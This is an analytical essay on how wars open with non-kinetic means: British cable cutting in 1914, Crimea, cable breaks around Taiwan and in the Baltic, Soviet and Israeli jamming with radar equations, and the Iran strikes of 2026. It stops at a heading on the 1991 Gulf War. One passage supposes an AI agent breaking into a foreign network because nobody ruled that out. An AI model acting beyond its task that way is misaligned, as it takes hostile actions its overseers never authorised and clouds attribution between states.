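# How wars open without gunfire: cable cutting, jamming, sabotage and cyber attack, and what they suggest about AI conflict

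## What a non-kinetic opening move is and what it is for

A non-kinetic opening move is an attacker's use of signals, software, access or deception, timed to shape the first hours or days of a war. States have cut cables, jammed radars, planted saboteurs and broken into computer networks just before an invasion or air strike, with effects ranging from great to very small.

The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a recent case. At 9:45 that morning, Tehran time, more than 100 aircraft took off in a single wave, and Tomahawk cruise missiles were the first weapons to strike from the sea. Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that US Cyber Command and US Space Command had acted before them. He called the two commands the "first movers" and credited them with "disrupting and degrading and blinding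 Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026).

Caine's statement is a claim by one side about its own success. Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026) noted that the statement lacked detail, and Breaking Defense (2026) found informed speculation about what Cyber Command had done but no official details. Evidence about such operations is often limited for a long time to a sentence or two from an official and some leaks.

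### Where the edges are

Soldiers borrowed the word "kinetic" from physics, where kinetic energy is the energy of a moving body. US officers use it constantly, but Berwanger (2019), in *Fire for Effect*, noted that the services had reached no consensus on a definition. Salas (2017), in *Integrating Lethal and Nonlethal Effects*, quoted a US Air Force definition that counted directed energy, such as laser and microwave beams, as kinetic. A one-line entry in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Non-Kinetic Means* classes directed energy as non-kinetic, along with hacking, chemical weapons and biological weapons. The officials who write joint doctrine, the rulebook that all the US services share, replaced "kinetic" and "non-kinetic" with "lethal" and "nonlethal".

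A narrower definition is more useful for studying how wars open. An action is non-kinetic if it works through signals, software, access or deception rather than blast or impact, which excludes chemical and biological weapons. The definition depends on the means rather than the result. Salas gives the example of planners who want to silence an enemy command post. They can bomb the building or attack its network, and either could silence the post, but only the network attack is non-kinetic.

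Some attacks, such as those with graphite bombs, are still hard to classify. A graphite bomb bursts in the air and scatters fine carbon filaments over power lines and transformers. The filaments conduct electricity, so the line shorts out or its protective switches cut the current. NATO warplanes used these bombs in May 1999 to knock out electricity to 70% of Serbia, according to *Despite Russian’s Visit, Clinton Firm on Kosovo* in the Los Angeles Times, and engineers restored the supply in less than a day. The damage is an electrical fault, but the attack belongs with the air strikes because aircraft had to fly over the country and drop munitions to cause it, and nobody below could doubt that they were under attack.

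The pagers that blew up in the hands of Hezbollah members in Lebanon and Syria in September 2024 are harder to classify. USIP's *Israeli Cyberattacks Cripple Hezbollah* treats the episode as a cyber attack. Experts quoted by Fortune (2024) thought it most likely that someone had tampered with the supply chain, perhaps building very small explosive devices into the pagers before delivery. The device attacks killed at least 42 people and wounded more than 3,500, according to The New Arab's *One year after deadly pager blasts, Hezbollah is still reeling* (2025). "Sabotage" describes the episode better than "cyber attack" because the devices reached Hezbollah through deception and killed people by exploding.

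Cutting a cable only just counts as non-kinetic, because somebody has to use physical force, such as dragging an anchor or swinging an axe. It counts because in practice it works like jamming or hacking. The physical damage is trivial, the effects that matter all come from the loss of signal, and the break can pass for an accident.

*Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield* (Williams, 2026) argues that attempts to separate digital from physical activity are becoming obsolete. That fairly describes how armed forces now plan. In January 2026, Brigadier General Ryan Messer told US senators that the Joint Staff had spent six months building a "nonkinetic effects cell" to work non-kinetic tools into the planning of any operation (*In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects 'at the Forefront'*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The distinction is still useful for understanding how wars open, because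 non-kinetic acts are the ones that can happen before the victim knows there is a war.

An opening move is an act carried out shortly before the first attack or together with it. The term excludes spying for its own sake and retaliatory hacks in the third week of a war. Former cyber operators told Breaking Defense that they expected a cyber plan for each phase of the Iran campaign, and that the work might shift towards intelligence gathering as the weeks went on. The same people using the same tools can therefore make an opening move at the start of a war and do a different job a few weeks later.

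### The basic tools

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with traffic until ordinary users cannot reach it. The attacker doesn't have to break into the system and damages nothing in it, so service returns once the flood stops or engineers filter it out. Volunteers with little skill can do it. The attack is only a nuisance unless it comes when people badly need the service.

A wiper is malicious software that destroys the data a device needs to run, or its firmware, the built-in code that starts it up. The attacker needs time to get into the system first, but the damage outlasts the attack because staff have to rebuild the machines from backups or replace them. *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, a March 2026 commentary from the British defence think-tank RUSI, lists a 2022 wiper attack on Albanian government systems among the past operations of Iran and its proxies. Albania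 expelled the Iranian ambassador over the attack.

Jamming drowns a radio or radar signal in noise. Spoofing sends a false signal that a receiver accepts as real, so that a ship's navigation display shows a believable but wrong position. A crew can usually tell that something is wrong when its signal is jammed, but may sail on unaware when it is spoofed. Williams reports that a maritime intelligence firm counted 1,100 instances of jamming and spoofing in the Gulf over a few days of the Iran war, and that nobody had yet established who was behind them.

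Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system in peacetime so as to disrupt it later. The best-documented example is Volt Typhoon, US agencies' name for a hacking group they tie to the Chinese state. The group logs in with valid accounts and uses administrative tools already on the network, which leaves defenders little foreign software to find. This practice is known as "living off the land". From the office computers, the group can move towards operational technology, the machines that run pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The agencies confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, some of them in Guam. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the agencies assessed "with high confidence" that the purpose was disruption, because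 the choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying. That assessment of purpose is well supported but still an inference, since a foothold looks much the same whether its owner means to use it, hold it as a threat or leave it alone.

Attribution is working out who carried out an attack, and with what confidence. States make this difficult on purpose. For example, RUSI notes that Iranian state hackers have posed as independent activists to keep their deniability. States can also make it difficult by accident. Iran shuts down its own internet in times of crisis, and Williams points out that outsiders then struggle to tell the shutdown from damage by an attacker.

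### Four purposes

An attacker uses non-kinetic tools at the start of a war to blind the enemy's sensors, isolate its commanders or its public, delay its mobilisation, or confuse it about who is attacking or whether it is under attack at all.

Blinding is the narrowest of these aims and the easiest to time. Aircraft need to stay hidden from radar only until they reach their targets, so an effect that lasts minutes can be enough. Lawfare credits Cyber Command with helping to blind Iranian air defences in this way during the US strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

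Isolation means cutting communication between people. Headquarters stops receiving reports, units stop receiving orders, or citizens lose contact with their government when it most needs to tell them what to do. The target can be a single building. According to RUSI, the attackers disrupted phone towers near Iran's supreme leader on 28 February 2026 so that no warning would reach his bodyguards.

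An attacker can delay a defender's forces by disrupting railways, ports, fuel and call-up systems, and the delay matters most when the defender is strong but far away. American officials worry about such delays to their own forces. TSA (2024), the US transport security agency, warned that Chinese cyber attacks in a conflict would "impede military readiness". The US intelligence community's 2025 threat assessment, as quoted by MeriTalk, predicted strikes aimed at "interfering with the deployment of U.S. forces", slowing decisions in Washington and spreading panic. It described the overall goal as deterrence. An attacker can therefore use delay and isolation in the hope that a country unable to move quickly will decide not to intervene at all.

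Confusion is different because it usually ends once an open attack begins. When missiles are landing, hardly anyone asks whether there is a war, and people seldom ask who started it. An attacker gains from confusion mainly in the hours before an open attack, or when no open attack will follow and the aim is to keep the victim arguing about what happened.

These purposes can also conflict. Heavy jamming blinds a radar but alerts its crew to an enemy's presence. Shutting down a phone network isolates the enemy's commanders, but it also prevents anyone from listening to their calls. Planners often have to decide whether hidden access to a system is more useful for gathering intelligence or as a weapon that may work only once.

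### Preparation, triggering and the first physical attack

An opening can be split into three moments: when the attacker prepares in peacetime, when it triggers what it has prepared, and when it first attacks physically. The gaps between them can differ greatly in length. Caine said the Iran operation took months, and in some cases years, of planning. President Trump's final order reached Central Command at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February, and the strikes began at 1:15 a.m., nine hours and 37 minutes later. Caine said the cyber and space effects came before the strikes but did not say when.

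Preparing a non-kinetic attack is slow, deniable and reversible. Volt Typhoon kept its access to some networks for at least five years, according to Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory*, and an attacker can abandon such access without anyone learning that it existed. Using the access to attack reveals it and usually means losing it. An attacker who intends to follow up with force therefore has good reason to strike soon afterwards, and that short interval is the only warning the defender gets from the non-kinetic attack itself. A defender who discovers the preparation learns what a rival could do but very little about when.

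Some non-kinetic attacks are never followed by fighting. A wiper attack without a subsequent invasion is a serious incident, but it turns out not to have been an opening move. The victim cannot know on the day of the attack whether an invasion will follow.

### What "AI conflict" can mean

People use "AI conflict" to mean at least three things. One is a war between states in which AI does substantial work in intelligence, cyber operations, targeting or weapons. The Iran war may already qualify, since Williams cites reports that the US military used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to help select targets for missile strikes.

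AI conflict can also mean a fight between states over AI projects. One government might hack, sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres, with or without using AI, because it fears what the rival is about to build.

AI conflict can also mean hostile action that an AI system takes without a government's order. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. Such an agent might break into a foreign network because nobody ruled that out when setting its task.

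The main subject here is wars in which states use AI and conflicts between states over AI, because in both, governments decide when and how to strike, and past openings show governments making such decisions. AI systems acting without orders matter chiefly because they complicate attribution. A government that finds an intruder in its power grid may now have to ask whether anyone sent it, as well as who.

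### The trouble with famous cases

Nearly every argument about future wars draws on past ones. For *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, Perkovich and Levite (2017) talked to senior policymakers in seven countries and found that they constantly used historical analogies, some apt and some not, to make sense of a technology with little record in war. They illustrate the danger with Lyndon Johnson, who defended the war in Vietnam by pointing to Hitler and Munich. Vietnam later became the standard analogy in American arguments about intervening elsewhere. They advise looking most closely at where a comparison fails.

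The available cases are skewed as well. People remember openings that worked and rarely write about those that failed, such as a jammer that didn't hide the bombers or a wiper that never ran. Other openings stay secret. When senators asked about Venezuela, where US forces had seized President Nicolás Maduro weeks earlier, Messer declined to discuss specific capabilities in an open session. Quiet periods leave no record, which may be the worst distortion of the three. Anyone who works backwards from a list of wars will find that hackers were in somebody's networks before many of them, and may conclude that intrusion signals a coming war. The count should also include the roughly 1,800 days, over five years, when Volt Typhoon's intruders were inside American networks and no war with China followed.

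Governments also choose what to reveal. Trump attributed the blackout in Caracas during the Maduro raid to "a certain expertise that we have", and Defense One read Caine's remarks on Iran as a sign of continued willingness to discuss cyber operations in public. A side that has just won has strong reason to publicize its abilities. Even an honest commander may not know how much the non-kinetic part contributed. Salas notes that planners can predict fairly well what a 500-pound bomb will do to a building, but that the US military had no comparably reliable way to measure what a jammer or an intrusion achieves. Official reports that a cyber attack took place are therefore much more reliable than official claims that it worked.

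## Cutting telegraph, telephone and internet cables

Britain's first offensive act of the First World War was to cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the prime minister on strategy, had decided on this in 1912, and a secret standing order was ready for the day war broke out.

### The British operation of August 1914

Britain declared war late on the evening of 4 August 1914. The cable ship Alert cut German cables on 5 August (Ashdown, 2021). *CS Alert*, Ashdown's paper, discusses whether the operation was an early form of offensive cyber. Many accounts name the wrong ship. In *The Zimmermann Telegram*, Barbara Tuchman credited the Telconia, relying on an interview with a retired naval officer decades after the event, and later writers repeated the mistake. The Telconia did take part in missions against German cables later in the war.

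Crews cut cables with the same equipment they use to repair them. The ship steams slowly across the cable's charted line, towing a grapnel (a heavy iron hook with several prongs) along the seabed on a long rope. When a prong catches the cable, a gauge on deck shows the strain on the rope rising. The crew winches the loop of cable up to the bow, chains it on both sides so that the ends cannot slip back into the sea, and cuts it. This is much quicker in the Channel than in mid-ocean because the Channel is shallow.

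The Alert cut five cables that ran from the German coast down the Channel. One went to Brest in France, one to Vigo in Spain, one to Tenerife, and two to New York via the Azores. A clean cut is fairly easy to repair, because engineers on shore can estimate the distance to the break from electrical measurements and a ship can splice in a new piece. A few days later the British returned and hauled in several thousand feet of the severed cable. The Allies eventually relaid some German cable into British and French ports for their own use.

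Germany could still communicate with the rest of the world, but only by routes its enemies could intercept. Its radio station at Nauen, near Berlin, could reach the United States, but anyone with a suitable receiver could listen. German diplomats also sent coded messages over the cables of neutral countries, first Sweden and later the United States, but those cables passed through Britain, where codebreakers read the traffic. In January 1917 they intercepted the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The telegram's publication helped bring the Americans into the war.

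The greatest benefit of the cut was the intelligence gained more than two years later. In the opening days the effects were smaller. Berlin had trouble reaching its colonies and ships overseas, and American newspapers got much of their war news through London. Germany already knew it was at war, so the cut gave it no new warning.

### Redundancy, ownership and repair

Cutting one cable achieves little if the traffic can move to another. In 1911 Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence calculated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa. The enemy would also have to cut them faster than British ships could repair them, so that all were out of service at once.

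Such counts can overstate or understate how easily a country can be isolated. Germany lost its five Channel cables in a single operation but was not isolated, because it had land lines to its neutral neighbours. A high count understates the risk if many cables share a weak point. Taiwan's digital ministry counted 14 international cables and 10 domestic ones in 2025, but the international cables come ashore at only a handful of places, so an attacker who could disable the landing stations would not need to find all 14 at sea.

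*The War*, a New Zealand newspaper article from August 1914, reported that Britain owned about 160,000 miles of cable and Germany 10,000. These figures are rough, since the national totals add up to about 60,000 miles more than the article's world total. The article concluded that Britain had "much more to lose than Germany" if the two sides started cutting cables. Britain did have more miles of cable to lose, but the cable cutting hurt Germany more.

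German cruisers attacked British cables. The Nürnberg cut the Pacific cable on 7 September 1914, according to The Lonsdale Battalion's *Chronological events*. But Britain could send messages another way round the world during repairs, and service on the Pacific line resumed within weeks. Britain also had the ships to make the repairs. Telegraph cables of the period broke often, and every 500 nautical miles needed an average of one repair voyage a year, so a network the size of Britain's would have needed roughly 300 voyages a year in peacetime. The crews of these ships already knew where the cables lay, and they could cut enemy cables as easily as they repaired British ones.

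When both sides cut cables, the side that owns most of the cables and repair ships gains most. It can restore its own service while denying repairs to the enemy, and it will probably control the cables that carry the enemy's diverted traffic. The advantage is less clear today, because private companies own most cables and a single cable often has owners from several countries. Repair is still a bottleneck. *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* (2026) describes it as complicated, expensive and potentially lengthy.

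China has been building up its position in undersea cables. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Hsu (2026) described the Chinese firm HMN Technologies as the fourth-largest builder of undersea cables, with more than 100 projects completed in 78 countries and regions. According to TechSpot, the commission has also noted that several Chinese research teams have published designs for cutting cables cheaply and quickly. These designs show an interest in the capability, but they don't show a plan to use it.

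### Crimea in 2014

An attacker with people on the ground can cut communications without a ship. On 27 February 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia seized the regional parliament in Crimea. The next day Ukrtelecom, then Ukraine's main fixed-line operator, reported that unknown men had taken over several of its communication hubs on the peninsula and that trunk fibre-optic cables had been damaged. It said landline, mobile and internet services had almost stopped, both within Crimea and between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine.

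Ukrtelecom did not identify the men. Russian forces or their local allies are the obvious suspects because they were taking control of the peninsula that week, but this is an inference. It is also unclear whether working telephones would have changed the outcome, since the government in Kyiv was only days old and Ukrainian units in Crimea offered almost no armed resistance. Russia's state operator Rostelecom laid a new cable across the Kerch Strait that spring, and Crimean traffic began to move onto Russian networks within months. If the Russian side did cut the old links, it also gained control of the new ones, as the side that cut cables in 1914 had done.

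### The cases around Taiwan

The Matsu islands belong to Taiwan but lie close to the Chinese coast. In February 2023 their two main cables to Taiwan failed six days apart. Taiwanese authorities blamed a Chinese fishing vessel for the first break and a Chinese cargo ship for the second. *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan* (Tong, 2026) reports that residents struggled to book medical appointments and businesses lost online orders and hotel reservations. A microwave radio link kept the islands connected at far below normal capacity. Some people bought Chinese SIM cards to pick up a signal from across the water, which moved their calls onto a network that Beijing can monitor. Tong notes that public evidence did not establish that Beijing had ordered anyone to interfere with the cables.

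In February 2025 Taiwan's coast guard detained the Hong Tai 58, a Togolese-flagged cargo ship with a Chinese crew, near a severed cable off the south-west coast. Officials in Taipei suspected deliberate harassment by Beijing, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan detains China-linked cargo ship over severed undersea cable* (2025). A court sentenced the captain to three years in prison. The verdict settled the captain's own responsibility but didn't show who, if anyone, ordered the cable cut.

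In a case that looked similar at first, a Chinese work barge, the Hai Hong Gong 66, damaged a cable off Dongyin, one of the Matsu islands, on 30 March 2026. Citing insufficient evidence, prosecutors announced in July that they would not charge the captain, according to Focus Taiwan's *Chinese barge captain not prosecuted over Dongyin subsea cable damage* (2026). CNA's *台馬3號海纜損壞案 工作船長罪嫌不足連江地檢不起訴* (2026) reports that the captain had been in touch with staff of Chunghwa Telecom, the cable's operator, before starting work. A saboteur would not normally do that, and prosecutors found it hard to call the damage even negligent, let alone deliberate.

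These cases, one of which led to a court judgment against a captain, are decent evidence that Chinese-crewed ships damage Taiwanese cables. They offer little public evidence that Beijing directed a campaign, but they don't rule one out, since a state that wanted deniability would choose ships like these.

### The cases in the Baltic

Baltic investigators have usually been able to identify the ship that broke a cable, because an anchor leaves a track on the seabed and ships broadcast their positions. They have found it much harder to establish why the anchor was down.

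The first of the recent cases began in October 2023, when the container ship Newnew Polar Bear damaged a gas pipeline and telecommunications cables between Finland and Estonia. Finnish investigators found a drag trail more than 50 miles long and recovered the ship's missing anchor. China did not cooperate with them, and the captain later faced charges in Hong Kong. *China Drops Criminal Charges Against Captain in Baltic Anchor Dragging Case* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that prosecutors there dropped the criminal damage charge on 18 November 2026, saying they could not locate key witnesses. The captain pleaded guilty to two minor negligence charges, and no court tested the defence's claim that the damage was an accident. In *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages*, Mok (2026) treats the case as a reason for countries that suffer such damage to run the prosecutions themselves.

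In November 2024 a Chinese ship, the Yi Peng 3, dragged its anchor for more than 100 miles, and two cables broke, one between Sweden and Lithuania and one between Finland and Germany. Swedish accident investigators could not determine whether the crew had lowered the anchor on purpose. In January 2025 the anchor of another ship, the Vezhen, broke a cable between Sweden and Latvia. Swedish prosecutors concluded within days that this was not sabotage and blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship.

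The Eagle S, an oil tanker linked to Russia and flying the Cook Islands flag, broke five cables on Christmas Day 2024. One was Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, which was out of service for about six months. Estlink 2's owners are claiming about €105 million from three of the ship's officers, roughly half of it for repairs, according to Martin (2026), in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*.

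According to Helsinki District Court's *District Court judgment in the crial case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025), the charge relied on the officers knowing that the anchor was in poor repair. Finnish prosecutors did not accuse them of damaging the cables intentionally. The court dismissed the case in October 2025 without deciding on guilt. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the sailor's home country can prosecute a sailor over an "incident of navigation" outside territorial waters, and the judges thought a dragging anchor was such an incident.

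The Court of Appeal disagreed on 27 August 2026. It accepted that the anchor might have dropped by accident and broken the first cable. But when Finnish authorities contacted the ship, the crew gave them false information about the anchors, and the ship sailed on and broke four more cables. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) identifies the central question as whether such cable damage can count as an incident of navigation at all. The appeal judges held that the later conduct could not count as one and returned the case to the lower court, but the three officers had already left Finland.

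The strongest finding of intent so far concerns the Fitburg, a cargo ship that dragged its anchor for about 130 kilometres on 31 December 2025, damaging two telecommunications cables and crossing seven other cables and a gas pipeline. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. The Maritime Executive's *Finland Jails Captain and Boatswain for “Intentional” Anchor Dragging* (2026) sets out the evidence. The anchor was up when the ship left Saint Petersburg and its locking mechanism worked, yet the drag marks began at the edge of Russian waters. The ship also kept going for about two hours after Finnish authorities first contacted it.

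Even in the Fitburg case, the prosecution did not claim that the captain had ordered the anchor lowered or that the boatswain had helped lower it. The judges decided that both men must have known about it. They also found that the purpose was to cause society as much harm as possible and that only chance had limited the damage, according to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026). That is a strong conclusion about purpose to draw from evidence that is mostly about what the men knew, and the defendants can appeal. The court did not examine whether the Russian state was involved.

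Officials from several countries around the Baltic and North Seas told Martin that their governments were increasingly confident that the breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. They said this before the Fitburg verdict, but the verdict is compatible with their view. A crew can knowingly drag an anchor without orders from Moscow, and the other breaks could still be accidents caused by old ships with bad equipment. The public evidence for a Russian sabotage campaign in the Baltic is weaker than the 2024 headlines suggested, but the Fitburg case is a good reason not to rule one out.

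### How surprising are two cuts in one week?

Undersea cables suffer an accidental fault about once every other day, or about 180 a year worldwide, according to Breaking Defense's *How the U.S. Should Push the Quad-Plus to Protect Undersea Cables* (2025). Whether two breaks close together suggest sabotage, as people often assume, depends on this rate.

Suppose that the world's cables fall into 20 regions with equal shares of the faults, and that each fault happens independently of the others. A region then has 9 faults a year, or an average of λ = 9/52 ≈ 0.17 a week. For independent events at a steady rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of two or more in a given week:

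P = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) ≈ 0.013

So a given region has about a 1.3% chance of two or more faults in a given week, and about a 50% chance of at least one such week in a year. Across all 20 regions, there is a double fault somewhere in about one week out of four. An analyst who calculates the odds only after hearing about two cuts in the news has in effect checked every region, so the 1.3% figure understates how likely such a coincidence was.

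The result is very sensitive to the local rate. In a quiet region with one fault a year, two in the same week should happen by chance about once a century, so a pair there deserves a serious investigation. Matsu is not quiet. Chunghwa Telecom counted 27 breaks in the islands' cables over the five years before the 2023 outage. At that rate, independent faults would produce two in the same week about once every four years. The 2023 pair was therefore unlucky but not astonishing. (Some of the earlier 27 may of course have been deliberate, in which case the rate of true accidents was lower.)

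Real faults tend to cluster, which makes pairs more common still. A storm can drag many anchored ships at once, and ships waiting for the same port share an anchorage, sometimes close to several cables. If all 9 of a region's yearly faults fell within 10 stormy weeks, those weeks would average 0.9 faults each. The region could then expect more than two double-fault weeks a year, over three times as many as if the faults were spread evenly. Earthquakes can break even more cables at once. One off southern Taiwan in December 2006 set off underwater landslides that broke nine cables, and 11 ships took 49 days to repair them.

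A single ship can also break several cables in one trip, as the Eagle S did. Its five breaks count as one event, whether the cause was sabotage or a faulty winch, so the number of breaks is weak evidence of intent. Investigators learn more from whether the anchor gear worked, how the ship moved, and what the crew did when told about the problem.

### Cutting off a country that has satellites

Undersea cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, and satellites cannot replace them. The 2Africa cable has a design capacity of up to 180 terabits per second. A Starlink satellite of the type first launched in 2023 handles about 0.1 terabits per second, shared among all the users beneath it. A country that lost all its cables would have to ration its remaining capacity.

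A government could still work under rationing. Orders to military units, diplomatic messages, calls to allies and video of an invasion take up little capacity compared with a population's ordinary use. Traffic that stays inside the country doesn't need international cables if the servers are there too. An attacker would therefore find it very difficult now to silence a government by cutting cables, and trying it just before an invasion would give the target a clear warning.

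A mass cut would hurt the economy more. Tong says Taiwan's semiconductor industry relies on exchanging data across borders to coordinate chip design, manufacturing and logistics. Banks and firms that use cloud services abroad would also suffer. On a smaller scale, the Matsu islands kept a signal throughout their 2023 cable outage, but daily life was still badly disrupted. Tong argues that planners should test whether backup systems can support the services people need in an outage, not just whether some connection survives.

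Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) examines mass cable sabotage alongside a quarantine or blockade. The two would reinforce each other. Repair ships could not safely work in waters that a hostile navy controlled, so an outage that would otherwise last weeks could last months.

Satellite links can also be attacked. Russian hackers disabled thousands of Viasat satellite modems as the invasion of Ukraine began in 2022, and an enemy can jam the radio signals that every satellite link depends on. CNAS's *Thwarting Communications Blackout* (2026) treats cables, satellites and the radio spectrum as parts of one contest over Taiwan's communications. An attacker who cuts the cables forces the defender to rely on radio, much as Britain did to Germany in 1914, and would probably be ready to jam it.

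## Jamming radar, radio and satellite navigation

A jammer only has to put enough noise on the enemy receiver's frequency to drown out the signal. It doesn't need hidden access to the enemy's equipment or a ship over the right stretch of seabed. The enemy's transmitter keeps working, and the effect ends as soon as the jammer stops or moves away. An attacker who opens a war with jamming therefore has to exploit the effect within minutes or hours.

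### Noise against an echo

A radar sends out a pulse and detects its reflection from an aircraft. The pulse spreads out as it travels, so the power that reaches the aircraft falls with the square of the distance, R. The aircraft scatters a little of that power back, and this weakens in the same way on its return, so the echo at the radar is proportional to 1/R⁴. Noise from a jammer on the aircraft travels only one way, so its power at the radar is proportional to 1/R². If the distance doubles, the noise falls to a quarter of its former strength and the echo to a sixteenth.

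USAFA ECE's *Demo — Jammer / J/S Explorer*, teaching material from the US Air Force Academy, gives the ratio of jamming J to signal S:

J/S = 4π P_j G_j R² / (P_t G_t σ)

P_j and P_t are the power of the jammer and of the radar. G_j and G_t are their antenna gains, which measure how tightly each antenna concentrates its power in one direction. The aircraft's radar cross-section, σ, measures in square metres how large it appears on radar. Because R² is on top of the fraction, the jammer's advantage shrinks as the aircraft approaches. At the "burn-through range" the echo becomes strong enough for the radar to detect the aircraft despite the noise.

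A course page on electronic warfare, *Objective 3.10*, works an example. A radar transmits 3,000 watts with a gain of 2,000. The aircraft has a cross-section of 20 square metres and carries a 100-watt jammer with a gain of 5. The radar can detect an echo as long as the noise is no more than 25 times stronger. Setting J/S to 25 and solving for R gives

R = √(25 × 3,000 × 2,000 × 20 / (4π × 100 × 5)) ≈ 691 metres

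In this exercise, a jammer with a thirtieth of the radar's power hides the aircraft until it is less than 700 metres away. The radar is weak, but detection range grows only with the square root of its power, so a radar 100 times as powerful would detect the same aircraft at 6.9 kilometres. The range also depends on how much noise the radar can tolerate. radartutorial.eu's *Radar Basics* assumes that the echo must be as strong as the noise, which would cut the range in the example to 138 metres. Stealth shortens the range too, and an aircraft with a hundredth of the radar cross-section can come to a tenth of the distance before burn-through.

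Noise interferes with a radar only if it falls within the radar's receiving band. According to USAFA ECE's *Reading — Electromagnetic Attack*, a "spot" jammer puts all its power on one narrow band, and a radar can escape it by changing frequency. A "barrage" jammer spreads its power across the whole range of frequencies at once. If it has to cover ten times the bandwidth, only about a tenth of its power falls within the radar's band, and the burn-through range in the example grows to 2.2 kilometres. An attacker who has learned the enemy's frequencies in peacetime can avoid much of this waste, which is one reason armed forces put so much effort into recording each other's radar signals.

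Aircraft can also confuse a radar by dropping chaff, bundles of metal strips cut to half the radar's wavelength, which produce a bright false echo. Or they can transmit imitation echoes, so that the radar crew tracks aircraft that don't exist. A "stand-off" jammer can transmit noise from a safe distance while other aircraft attack, but its signal usually has to enter the radar from the side, where the antenna is much less sensitive.

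Radio links behave differently because the wanted signal also travels one way. The ratio of signal to noise at a radio receiver is

S/N = P_t G_t R_j² / (P_j G_j R_t²)

where R_j is now the distance from the jammer to the receiver and R_t the distance from the friendly transmitter. A radio jammer gets more effective as it approaches its victim. In another example from *Objective 3.10*, an aircraft tries to cut the radio link to a missile site. It just fails at 75 kilometres and succeeds at 50.

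### Czechoslovakia, 1968

At about midnight on 20 August 1968, fifteen or sixteen Soviet divisions and smaller allied forces entered Czechoslovakia from three directions while airborne troops flew towards key locations, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *From Spring Part Two*. The aim was to remove a reformist communist government before it could call for resistance.

The Soviet air force jammed Czechoslovak air defences and dropped chaff to cover the airlift. The Space Review's *The wizard war in orbit (part 4)* quotes a declassified US Defense Intelligence Agency report from that October, which placed the activity mainly east and southeast of Prague, where it would "screen and protect Soviet air movements". Czechoslovakia's missiles were Soviet-made, so the attackers already knew how to interfere with them. The quoted passages give no duration, but the screen was needed only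 until the transport aircraft had landed.

The Space Review calls the jamming successful. It probably disrupted the radars, but the invasion was a poor test of whether that mattered, because Czechoslovakia's leaders had appealed to their forces not to resist. Deception also helped the invaders. According to Raffensperger, officials at Prague's Ruzyne airport were waiting at 1:30 a.m. to greet a special flight from Moscow. About 100 Soviet soldiers in plain clothes got off it and seized the terminal and control tower without firing a shot.

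The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the jamming during the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia was not meant to blind NATO, since it apparently avoided the frequencies of NATO radars and the chaff was in the wrong places to hide the operation from the West. Mastny (2005), in *Was 1968 a Strategic Watershed of the Cold War?*, reports that interference from the jamming of Czechoslovak communications still strained NATO's monitoring system, but did not paralyse it. NATO headquarters first learned of the invasion from news agencies, but Mastny blames the delay on dispatchers who saw no urgency in passing on the intercepts.

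Soviet forces were much less successful at stopping radio broadcasts. Within hours, Czech radio workers were reporting the occupation on an improvised network that broadcast from at least 15 places. They continued until 29 August, after their leaders had signed an agreement in Moscow. The CIA's *Broadcasting in the Czechoslovak Crisis* (1968) explains the Soviet failure. The country had at least four million radio sets, and about three quarters of them could receive several wavebands. The Soviets jammed mostly by playing their own music and news station on the same frequencies. This blocked some channels, but listeners moved to others.

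The CIA attributed much of this to poor planning. Soviet planners must have known where the high-powered transmitters were, but unit commanders apparently lacked complete information about the sites and clear orders to occupy them. The planners seem to have expected a cooperative Czech government to take over at once. The Soviet Union had also stopped regular jamming of Western stations in 1963 and had probably dismantled much of the equipment. Keeping a whole population from hearing the news for a week was much harder than hiding an airlift for one night.

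### The Bekaa Valley, 1982

Israel attacked Syrian air defences in Lebanon on 9 June 1982, opening an air battle in a war that had begun three days earlier, when Israeli troops crossed into Lebanon. Syria had 19 surface-to-air missile batteries in and around the Bekaa Valley. Many had been there for about a year, which gave Israel time to photograph them with drones and record their radar signals from aircraft.

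The attack began in the early afternoon with drones and decoys that looked like attacking aircraft on Syrian screens. Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired, which revealed the radars' positions and left launchers empty. Israeli aircraft jammed the radars. Ground units and other aircraft fired missiles at them, and bombers then attacked the launchers. Israel destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries in about two hours.

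Israel also jammed the radio links between Syrian fighter pilots and their controllers on the ground. The pilots depended on those controllers to direct them to their targets, so many flew into combat with little idea where the Israelis were. By Israel's count, Syria lost more than 80 aircraft over several days and Israel lost none in air-to-air combat. Syria admitted to fewer losses, but nobody seriously disputes that Israel won.

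Israel needed to blind the Syrian batteries electronically only for that afternoon, because its bombs destroyed them. It is impossible to say how much of the result came from jamming alone, because Israel also had airborne radar, better aircraft and missiles, and better-trained pilots, and Syria had left its batteries in places that Israel had studied for months.

### The first night of the 1991 Gulf War

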